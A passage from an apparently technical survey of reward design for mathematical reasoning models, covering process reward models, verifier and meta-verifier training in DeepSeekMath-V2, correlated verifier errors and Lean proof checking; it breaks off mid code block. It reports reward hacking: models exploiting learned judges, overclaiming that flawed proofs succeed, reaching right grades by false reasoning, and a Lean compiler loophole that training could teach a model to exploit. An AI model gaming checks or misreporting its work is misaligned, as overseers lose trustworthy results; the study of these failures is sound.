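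*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) supports this explanation. Judges trained on continuation labels did worse on ProcessBench than judges trained on labels from people or from a language model that read the steps. The researchers then kept only solutions where the language model and the continuations agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of 860,000 examples, and training on them gave much better results than training on all the continuation labels. The judges performed almost equally well when the task was to choose the best of several solutions. Good results on that task, which Lightman's team and the Math-Shepherd team both used as a test, are therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognize correct steps.

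### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

Several of the Math-Shepherd researchers worked at DeepSeek, so the company knew the method well when it developed R1. It tried PRMs early in the project and gave them up, for reasons listed in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether each one is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that using a model to reward steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining that model to keep up would complicate the whole process.

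ProcessBench shows that the first two difficulties arise even in mathematics. Some solutions had a line break after every short statement, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph, so Zheng and colleagues had another model divide them again. The experts only had to check the solutions, but they hesitated over problems they could not solve themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers still had to discard about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed. Long traces with abandoned attempts would be harder to label.

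"Inevitably" is stronger than the published evidence on PRMs. Uesato's team and the Math-Shepherd team both trained models against step scores, and accuracy improved. But Uesato's training had at most five rounds, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. A longer run gives a model more chances to find what a judge overrates. DeepSeek had seen this happen with its helpfulness score, and Huang and colleagues' answer verifier failed after about 450 steps. Avoiding a learned judge was reasonable for training on R1's scale.

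### Does step feedback need less data?

A common argument for rewarding each step is that final answers carry too little information. Imagine 20 junctions in a row, each with two exits that both lead to the next junction. There are 40 exits but 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. With a score for each exit, someone could learn the best route from a few dozen observations. With only the total for each whole route, it might seem that they would have to try an enormous number of routes.

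In 2025, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this intuition is wrong under standard assumptions about the data. Learning from outcomes takes more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. If that factor were the square of the number of steps, it would be 400 for 20 steps, far less than the million or so suggested by the number of routes.

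The assumption concerns coverage, meaning that the training data must include the kinds of choices a good solution makes. The usual way to state it is

d_π(s, a) ≤ C · d_data(s, a) for every situation s and action a

Here d_π(s, a) is how often a good policy π meets situation s and takes action a, d_data(s, a) is how often this happens in the data, and C is a constant. If C is large, the data rarely contain what the good policy does, and learning takes more examples. At the junctions, the data need to include every good exit but not every good combination of exits.

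This assumption is harder to meet for language models. The situation before a step includes everything the model has written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Covering the last steps of good solutions therefore requires covering whole solutions. This is consistent with GRPO, where the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails.

Jia and colleagues also proved that if a verifier is available, or if a model can continue from any point, an "advantage function" can serve as an optimal process reward. For a task scored only on the answer, a step's advantage is the change it makes to the chance of a right answer. If that chance is 60% before Mia's multiplication and 90% after "3 × 8 = 24", the step earns 0.3. If "3 × 8 = 25" lowers it to 25%, that step earns −0.35. Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate these chances, so the difference between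 one label and the next can serve as a reward for progress.

The researchers conclude that any advantage of step feedback in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. Their result agrees with Uesato's finding that step and outcome feedback gave similar accuracy. However, their theorem is about how much data a learner needs to get high rewards. A reward based on the chance of a right answer does not penalize a false step that leaves that chance unchanged, so the theorem gives no reason to expect outcome rewards to produce true steps.

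### Adding step scores to GRPO

Basic GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. Step scores could correct this, and *VeriGate* (2026) cites several studies in which PRMs improved credit assignment and learning efficiency. But PRMs learn from imperfect labels, and a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better. *VeriGate* therefore considers it risky to use a PRM as the main reward, and uses a verifier to gate the step-level supervision.

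Suppose a gate sets the reward to the PRM's score for the whole solution if the answer is right, and to 0 if it is wrong. Among the eight pencil traces from the section on DeepSeek-R1, the sound trace then gets 0.93, the trace that reaches the right answer through two cancelling errors gets 0.005, and the six with wrong answers get 0. The group's mean reward is 0.117, with a standard deviation of 0.307.

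| Trace | Advantage with an answer reward | Advantage with the gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Cancelling errors, right answer | +1.73 | −0.36 |
| Wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.38 |

With the answer reward alone, the update made "3 × 8 = 25" more likely and "3 × 8 = 24" less likely. With the gated reward, the false step gets −0.36, so it becomes less likely. The true step gets +2.65 once and −0.38 four times, for a total of +1.13, so it becomes more likely.

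With this gate, a model gets no reward for a persuasive solution with a wrong answer. It could still learn to write solutions with right answers in whatever style the PRM overrates, because the gate does not correct their scores. And if the PRM misses the cancelling errors, the false step is still rewarded.

### Steps that a program can check

In 2026, researchers returned to step rewards for tasks where a program, rather than a learned judge, can check individual steps as reliably as it checks an answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts such a program with a PRM, which predicts whether a step is right and can be gamed. The program checks the step against a fixed rule and needs no labelled steps. The paper takes its rules from the declared types of each operation's inputs and outputs. Such a rule can check a step's form completely without establishing that the step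 is correct. For example, a check that the product of whole numbers is a whole number would accept 25 when the correct product is 24.

In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) applied the idea to medical evidence. Before reviewers combine the results of clinical trials, they assess the risk that each trial's design biased its result. Published guidelines set out criteria for this assessment and rules for deriving a rating from them. Suppose a guideline requires a rating of high risk whenever researchers could choose which patients received the drug. If a trace contains both that finding and a low-risk rating, a program can detect the contradiction without any medical knowledge.

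Rewarding such steps raised F1 by up to 6.5% over rewarding only the final label. F1 here measures how well the model's labels matched the correct ones. Pronesti and colleagues also report that the steps agreed much better with the final labels and made better use of the evidence. This is encouraging because medicine is mostly not a verifiable domain. But the method needs a guideline that already spells out the reasoning, and most medical decisions don't have one.

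Chess allows a more detailed test, because a chess engine can evaluate almost any claim about a position. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first trained models to imitate 10,000 traces with a fixed layout. Each trace considers three candidate moves. For each one it states facts such as whether the move captures a piece, the likely continuation, and the player's chance of winning. A program can find these claims by their position in the text and compare them with the engine's analysis. The training reward was

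R = R_form + R_acc + λ Σₖ wₖrₖ

R_form rewards the layout, and R_acc rewards the right move. Each rₖ scores one kind of claim from 0 to 1, wₖ is its weight, and λ sets how much the claims count compared with the move.

Some claims are much easier than others, so the weights change during training. If μₖ is the model's recent average score on claim k, the weight is proportional to exp((1 − μₖ)/T), with a minimum so that no claim is ignored. Suppose there are only two kinds of claim, the model averages 0.9 on captures and 0.4 on winning chances, and T is 0.25. Captures then get a weight of 0.12 and winning chances 0.88, so most of the reward depends on winning chances, where the model still does badly.

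The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on new chess puzzles. The win-rate error is in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages.

| Measure | Imitation only | Then GRPO on the move | Then GRPO on the move and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the best move | 21.2 | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| Engine's top moves among those considered | 20.7 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
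| Average error in stated win rates | 31.0 | 45.2 | 21.8 |
| Continuation matched the engine's | 32.3 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Chose the move it had rated highest | 96.1 | 72.1 | 97.8 |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the written analysis worse. In over a quarter of the positions, the model recommended one move after giving another a higher chance of winning in its trace. Rewarding the claims as well kept the accuracy and made the analysis better than before reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, where training on answers alone raised accuracy but led to more arithmetic errors within the steps.

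These results fit the theory of Wen and colleagues that outcome rewards improve traces only if bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. A model can learn to spot a winning move without learning to estimate win rates, so a false estimate does not lower its outcome reward. The reward on claims penalizes such errors even when the move is right.

The model could have picked its move first and then given it the highest win rate, so the final row of the table does not prove that it chose the move by comparing win rates. Accuracy also barely changed when the claims became more accurate, which suggests that the model did not depend much on them to find the move. Program-checked rewards made the steps more correct, but a separate test is needed to show whether the model used them.

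The requirements also limit where the method can work. The engine that checks the claims could have chosen a better move by itself, and the fixed layout leaves the model little room to develop its own way of reasoning, which DeepSeek had hoped to encourage with R1-Zero. For tasks with less structure, someone still has to judge the steps. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, researchers who have extended PRMs to agents, which act over many steps, usually estimate an action's value from the task's eventual outcome. Their labels, like Math-Shepherd's, therefore measure how likely an action is to lead to success.

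## DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to grade proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was hard to determine, and it avoided model judges because R1 might learn to exploit them. In November 2025, ten months after releasing R1, the company trained a model on proofs and used model judges to score them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) argues that outcome rewards reinforce bad reasoning when it reaches the right answer, and that they cannot score proofs of the many theorems that have no final answer to check.

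The method trains a verifier to grade proofs, a meta-verifier to check the verifier's criticisms, and a generator to write proofs and assess them. The proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, so no program can confirm the verdicts.

### Rewarding the right grade

The team collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, favoring olympiads and team selection tests, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. The drafts were short and full of errors, so the team had the model revise them several times. Experts then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

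The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists any flaws and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, its reward is

R = R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. For a proof that experts scored 0, the verifier receives a reward of 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and 0 for a perfect score.

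This is an outcome reward for grading, and it has the usual weakness that a correct score can come from false reasoning. R1's inequality proof in the Open Proof Corpus fails because it replaces a sum S with its smallest possible value, 3. A verifier might reject the proof because it wrongly believes that S can be less than 3. The verifier would still earn the full reward, since its score of 0 is right.

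### Checking the criticisms

To close this loophole, experts also graded the verifier's analyses, according to whether the flaws it named existed and justified its score. DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to predict these grades and added its rating to the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

Because the terms multiply, a correct score with an invented flaw now earns nothing if the meta-verifier rates the analysis 0.

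On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores matched the experts' no better than before. The meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the training reward, so one would expect them to rise, and some of the rise could come from analyses that exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more independent evidence in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a verifier in a similar way, but their meta-verifier could compare each analysis with one written by an expert. On 94 held-out proofs, a verifier rewarded only for its verdict rejected 67.3% of the flawed ones. Rewarding its reasons as well raised this to 72.1%, an encouraging gain but one of fewer than five proofs. The verifier still accepted about as many sound proofs as before.

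The loophole is also common in practice. Kong and colleagues tested strong models on 888 expert-graded proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for good reasons | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.7 | 55.1 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4 | 55.8 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0 | 39.1 | 6.0 |
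| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3 | 32.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1 | 35.0 | 3.6 |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but gave a wrong or incomplete explanation for about a quarter of those rejections. These error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because the researchers chose proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed.

Training on verdicts alone can also make a verifier's writing incoherent. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier that guesses between "correct" and "incorrect" earns the reward half the time, so training can reinforce nonsense that happens to end in the right verdict. Once repeated phrases and abrupt verdicts appeared, severe decline often followed within five to ten training steps. GRPO's weighting by length worsened the problem because, early in training, verifiers tend to accept proofs in a few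 words and reject them at length, which gave a lucky acceptance more weight per token than a careful rejection. The researchers changed the weighting and withheld the reward from garbled responses.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

DeepSeek could have rewarded the generator with the verifier's score alone. But when the team asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof Y followed by an assessment Z, with a score s′ for its own work. The reward is

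R = R_format · (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Y = s

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta(Z)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, and R_meta(Z) is a rating of the self-assessment, made the same way as the ratings of the verifier's analyses.

Suppose the generator submits the flawed inequality proof in the right format and the verifier scores it 0. If the generator declares the proof perfect, s′ is 1, so

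R = 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × (1 − |1 − 0|) × R_meta = 0

If it instead scores the same proof 0 and correctly describes the flaw, R_meta is 1 and

R = 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × (1 − |0 − 0|) × 1 = 0.24

A sound proof gets a reward of 1 if the generator also rates it as sound, and 0.76 if the generator wrongly scores it 0. The generator therefore never gets a higher reward for admitting that its proof failed than for writing a sound one.

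The extra term also lets the model learn from problems it cannot solve. With a reward for the proof alone, it would learn nothing from a GRPO group in which every proof scores 0. Suppose the model admits the flaws in two of eight such proofs and claims success in the other six. With the extra term, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, the same values as for two right answers out of eight in the pencil problem.

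However, the reward does not favor caution. Suppose the generator thinks its proof has a probability p of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. If R_meta is 1 whenever the self-assigned score is right, the expected reward for the assessment is 0.24p for claiming success and 0.24(1 − p) for admitting failure. Claiming success gives the higher expected reward whenever p is above one half, so a model that is 60% sure should call its proof perfect. The model also gets the full assessment reward for calling a flawed proof perfect if the verifier misses the flaw too.

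### How the verifier labels its own training data

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new examples to keep finding them. DeepSeek had earlier cited the need to retrain a judge as a reason not to use one, but DeepSeekMath-V2 makes retraining part of the method. Each round first improves the verifier, then trains a generator that starts from the verifier's weights.

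Experts labelled the new proofs at first, with the help of several model analyses of each proof. Shao and colleagues noticed that it is easier to check a reported flaw than to find one, and automated the work as follows:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes m checks of whether the flaw is real. The analysis is valid if most of the checks confirm it.
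3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported flaw survives the checks, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Six analyses score a proof 1, and two score it 0. If at least three of five checks confirm the criticism in each analysis that scored it 0, the proof's label is 0. If the checks confirm neither criticism, the label is 1. If they confirm only one, the proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

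In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. The team says quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but gives no figure.

A low score is more trustworthy than a score of 1, because it rests on a specific flaw that several checks have confirmed, while a score of 1 means only that the checks found no flaw. If the verifier cannot detect a certain kind of error, the procedure will label proofs with that error as perfect, and the next verifier will learn to accept them.

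Yang and colleagues measured how often unanimous model verdicts on proofs match human ones. They kept a proof only if five verdicts from three different models agreed, then had people check samples from 30 groups of proofs, each from one combination of problem source, writing method and model. They rejected 12 groups because the models' verdicts matched the human ones too rarely. In the 18 groups they accepted, the average match was 94.3%. DeepSeek's procedure is different because it checks each criticism, but this result shows why a human audit is still useful when several models agree.

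### Contest results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, the final model both wrote and checked the proofs. It began with 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferably critical ones, and wrote a revised proof for each proof-analysis pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds. If each revised proof also gets 64 analyses, a full search takes more than half a million analyses per problem.

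Human experts graded the model's best proof for each contest problem. The model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. All three contests took place before the model's release, so solutions may have leaked into its training data and helped it.

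Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also solved five of the six IMO problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the olympiad certified Google's result, and former medalists graded OpenAI's.

DeepSeek's experts also graded the model's answers to IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The model beat Google's gold-medal system on the easier half and came close to it on the harder half.

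DeepSeek's own verifier graded the remaining results. On 91 in-house problems, the model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek had trained its generator to satisfy that verifier's standards and had not trained the other models to do so. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, repeated self-revision raised the model's scores. Experts would need to grade those proofs to show how much of the improvement was real.

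### Do repeated readings catch a hidden flaw?

The search and the automatic labels both rely on the assumption that a proof is more likely to be valid if many readings find nothing wrong. Suppose each reading misses a certain flaw with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that n readings all miss it is qⁿ. Even if q is 90%, the chance that 64 readings all miss it is only 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%.

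But the readings all come from one model, so they may miss the same errors. Suppose one in ten flawed proofs has an error that the model never recognizes, and q is 90% for the rest. Then 10% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 10.1%, of the flawed proofs pass all 64 readings, and more readings cannot reduce this below 10%.

Requiring every reading to approve can also reject good proofs. If each reading wrongly objects to a sound proof 1% of the time, the proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. DeepSeek's labelling procedure reduces this problem by checking each objection.

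A majority vote avoids such rejections but misses subtle flaws. If each reading misses a flaw 90% of the time, only about six of 64 readings will catch it and the vote will accept the proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found that majority voting was nearly useless for detecting errors, while rejecting a proof if any one reading found an error worked better. DeepSeek used majority votes of eight and 32 readings for the results that its own verifier graded, so those scores may be too high.

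Kong and colleagues tested repetition directly by having their trained verifier read each of the 94 held-out proofs eight times and counting a proof as accepted only if the verifier accepted it all eight times. The last column shows what would happen if the readings were independent and equally reliable on every proof.

| | One reading | Eight readings | Eight independent readings |
|---|---|---|---|
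| Flawed proofs accepted | 23.0% | 15.0% | 0.0008% |
| Sound proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |

Both figures barely changed, so the eight readings mostly repeated the same verdict. Repetition still removed about a third of the false acceptances, but most of the errors that one reading missed were missed by all eight. The sample is small and the result comes from a different verifier, so 15% is not an estimate of DeepSeek's error rate, but the result is strong evidence against treating repeated readings as independent.

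DeepSeek's expert-graded results are more reassuring. Every contest problem that the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 readings, and on the others the model usually identified the real flaws. But the test was small, since there were only four problems across the three contests that the model did not fully solve.

### Varying the reader

If one model misses a certain kind of error, a second model may still catch it. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) had three models check attempts at an open problem about error-correcting codes. Gemini 3.1 Pro approved three attempts that claimed to solve the problem, and called one "mathematically rigorous". GPT-5.4 rejected all three. No expert has judged these attempts, but a system that relied on Gemini alone would have reported all three as solutions.

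The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave no usable verdict in 10 of the 12 rounds of checking because of technical errors. The system recorded each failure as a rejection and required unanimous approval, so in those rounds it would have rejected even a perfect proof. An operator who saw only the final verdicts could not tell rejections caused by these errors from rejections based on careful checking.

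*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models also tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. As models improve, a second model may therefore add less protection against the first one's mistakes.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models could detect most proof errors when given several prompts, each with a different checking strategy. But some of these prompts led the models to reject up to 37.3% of the correct proofs, so the prompts needed further tuning before they could serve as a general check.

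### Natural-language verifiers on research problems

Contest problems have known solutions, and an expert can settle most disputes about a proof in a few hours. Research problems are a harder test for verifiers, because the argument may be new and may rely on obscure results. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

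Aletheia's verifier marked 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 of the 200, or 68.5%, fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

The 68.5% is a share of the answers the verifier accepted, not of all wrong answers. Correct answers were rare, so even a fairly selective verifier would accept more wrong answers than right ones. If Aletheia wrote one answer per problem and its verifier rejected no correct ones, the verifier accepted about 22% of the wrong answers. That makes it a useful filter for a team that plans to read the accepted answers, but its acceptance is not enough to establish that a proof is correct.

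*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Its system separately checks whether the proof addresses the stated problem, whether its citations are accurate, and whether each step follows. Using GPT-5.5 both to write and to check proofs, the system wrote 214 proofs for research problems and accepted 17, all of which experts also accepted.

Seventeen proofs is a small sample. Even if 16% of the proofs the verifier accepted were wrong in the long run, there would be about a 5% chance that 17 in a row were correct. In the team's earliest attempts, using the same model to write and check proofs had led to more false acceptances, even in separate sessions. The structured checks may therefore be a large part of why none of the 17 was wrong, but newer models and different problems could also explain some of the difference from Aletheia.

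First Proof, the test built from mathematicians' unpublished work, allows a comparison with expert referees. In its informal first batch, early in 2026, a majority of assessors accepted each of six answers from Aletheia. Aletheia released no solution to the other four problems, according to *RMA* (2026). DeepSeek's self-assessment reward encourages this kind of restraint.

ProofCouncil (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) solved six of the ten problems in the second batch. In this system, one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticizes it over many rounds. The critic remembers its earlier comments, but a fresh critic must also accept the final version. On one problem, the critic with a memory accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, and fresh critics rejected all seven. A critic can therefore miss some flaws because of what it has already read, and a fresh critic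 can catch them.

Starting again did not help on another problem. The critic accepted a proof that depended on a technical claim its cited sources did not support, and the referees rejected the proof. When the researchers later showed it to GPT-5.5 Pro, the model partly identified the weak point but judged that the proof needed only minor revisions. It rated the gap as serious only after being shown a human solution. The critic also made the opposite mistake, rejecting every version of a proof that the referees accepted.

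DeepSeek's grading rules would be stricter about such a citation, since a proof that relies on a published result without proving it cannot get a full score. This guards against false citations in contests, but research papers routinely build on earlier theorems, so a verifier for research has to check the cited sources.

ProofCouncil did better in the third batch, whose results came out in October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that referees accepted nine of its ten answers, with two or three referees judging each answer. GPT-6 Astra had seven accepted, and the other three systems had four, three and none. These scores measure the performance of whole systems, not how often their verifiers passed a wrong proof.

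A verifier can also approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 other open problems, and researchers reviewed 21 of the outputs. They found no false proof among those that claimed to solve the stated problem, but two outputs had solved easier versions of the problems. The critic is unlikely to catch this because it shares the author's reading of the question. Aletheia also gave 50 technically correct answers that missed Erdős's meaning, because of misreadings or faulty problem statements. Feng and colleagues note that even a formally verified proof needs an expert to confirm that it addresses the intended question.

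## Lean: proofs checked by a computer

Model graders can miss the same flaw in a proof even if they read it many times. A proof assistant removes the need for a grader's judgment. The author writes both the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every inference against fixed logical rules. Most recent AI work with proof assistants uses Lean and its community library of formalized mathematics, Mathlib.

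### A short Lean proof

In Lean, the pencil problem and a proof of its answer can look like this:

```
theorem pencils (bought left : Nat)
    (h1 : bought = 3 * 8) (h2 : bought = left + 5) : left = 19 := by
  have h3 : bought = 24 := by omega
  omega
```

The first two lines are the statement that if Mia bought 3 × 8 pencils, and this number equals the pencils left plus the 5 she gave away, then 19 are left. The last two lines are the proof, which derives first that she bought 24 pencils and then that 19 are left.

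The word "omega" calls a tactic, a program that searches for proofs in whole-number arithmetic. Tactics can be long and complicated, but nobody has to trust them, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks their output. A tactic must write out the proof it finds as a chain of elementary inferences, and the kernel checks each one. If the author writes 25 instead of 24, no valid chain of inferences proves that line from the assumptions, and Lean reports an error there, even if a second error later in the proof would cancel the first.

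This proof omits the subtraction, as does the incomplete trace "3 × 8 = 24, so the answer is 19", but in Lean the tactic has to supply the missing step before the kernel will accept the result. An accepted proof is therefore correct and sufficient, and its middle steps have ground truth, as its conclusion does. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof writing an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

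The checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a fake proof of a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The proof uses a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If the piece's position is extremely distant, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returns the whole text. The proof uses this mismatch to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

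The proof used an option called native_decide, which accepts the result of running compiled code, so readers have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. The kernel was not at fault. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem showed the extra one. Lean's developers merged a first fix within about three hours and a complete one five days later. Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code, so models can help find such loopholes. A training program that rewarded every proof Lean accepted, without checking its axioms, could teach a model to exploit these loopholes.

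### AlphaProof and the checker as a reward

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof became the first system to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formally checked proofs. According to Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover both used the proof checker to grade proofs automatically during training. The model attempts many proofs, learns from those that pass, and moves on to harder problems, without needing human labels.

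The simplest reward is 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward that a proof earns only if every step is valid. Suppose the eight pencil traces from the section on DeepSeek-R1 were Lean proofs that stated each calculation. An answer check rewarded two of them, but Lean would accept only the sound one, so training would make the false step "3 × 8 = 25" less likely and the true step "3 × 8 = 24" more likely. The reward that combined an answer check with a process reward model had the same effect, but Lean doesn't rely on a learned judge that could be fooled.

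A proof with one bad line still gets the same reward as a proof that is wrong throughout, and the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Both problems get worse as theorems get harder. Tan describes several responses. Goedel-Prover, an open model, tried up to 25,600 candidate proofs on its hardest problems. Other systems split a theorem into smaller statements and prove them separately, or show the model Lean's error messages so it can repair the proof. An answer check cannot provide such messages because it does not identify where a solution failed.

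### Why formal proving lagged in 2025

In 2025, models were much better at writing proofs for people than for Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two on PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems with formal statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ordinary proofs for 114 of the problems, and human judges accepted almost 83% of them. The best formal model, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved under 19% of the benchmark. The sets of problems were not identical, but that can hardly explain a fourfold gap. Another formal system, Seed-Prover, reached 50%, but it worked as an agent over many steps and Gemini did not.

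The gap was wider in advanced algebra. For *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians choose 100 problems at about graduate level (FATE-H) and 100 at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams (FATE-X). Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra, given two and a half hours for five problems, solved 73% of FATE-H and 21% of FATE-X.

The models usually worked out a proof in ordinary language before translating it into Lean. Experts graded one attempt at the ordinary-language proof, and Lean checked up to 64 attempts at the formal proof. All figures are percentages.

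| Model | FATE-H, ordinary proof | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, ordinary proof | FATE-X, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimina-Prover | 35 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Translating proofs into Lean was the main obstacle. Of the 71 FATE-H attempts in which R1's ordinary proof was correct, 70 cited Mathlib theorems that did not exist or misused real ones, and 70 contained Lean syntax or type errors. A failed Lean check was therefore weak evidence that R1's mathematics was wrong.

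A model can train against a very strict verifier and still write poor informal reasoning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was trained with Lean checking its proofs, but its informal proofs were correct far less often than R1's, and about as often as those of V3, the chat model built on the same base. Jiang and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-Prover-V2 ran into trouble, it tended to start over or change its wording without finding the flaw. R1 had much broader training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Lean.

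### Formal proving in 2026

The gap has since become much smaller. Tan reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), by September 2026 nobody needed to write Lean code by hand any more, because AI could generate it.

The blog's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and Wiles took about a year to repair it. A community project to formalize the proof began in 2024, and people expected it to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents completed a Lean proof in 11 days.

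The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating well. They succeeded on a platform that kept a map of the theorem statements and showed which results depended on which others, so each agent could work on one statement without remembering the whole project. The agents followed a known, simplified version of Wiles's proof, and a researcher occasionally told them what to do next. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. In Lean, anyone can trace which results a theorem depends on and so tell which parts of the finished proof are needed, but an ordinary reasoning trace has no such record.

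Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the community project, compiled the code himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard confirmed that it proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics", but said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians had already accepted Wiles's proof, so the achievement was checking it by computer.

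People may be unable to follow a proof that Lean accepts. The Fermat proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. According to Anthropic's technical report, the proof includes about 533,000 supporting lemmas, is mostly machine-written, and is not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib. The company also published a written walk-through, and it thinks formal proofs should not replace explanations that people can understand. Lean doesn't check that such an explanation matches the formal proof.

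Lean also does not check the trace that led to the proof. A model may start with a mistaken argument, try variations until Lean accepts one, and submit only that one. This doesn't matter to a mathematician who wants to know if the theorem is true, but it does matter to someone who wants to use the trace to learn how the model solves problems or whether its reasoning is reliable elsewhere. Models can also use Lean while they reason. Anthropic reports that Claude appears to use partial formal proofs to test its ideas while working on new results.

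### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether the statement says what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. A correct formal version says that for every number n there is a number p such that p is greater than n, p is prime, and p + 2 is prime:

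∀ n, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)

Now suppose the author replaces the first "and" (∧) with "implies" (→). The statement looks almost the same, and Lean accepts this proof of it:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ p : Nat,
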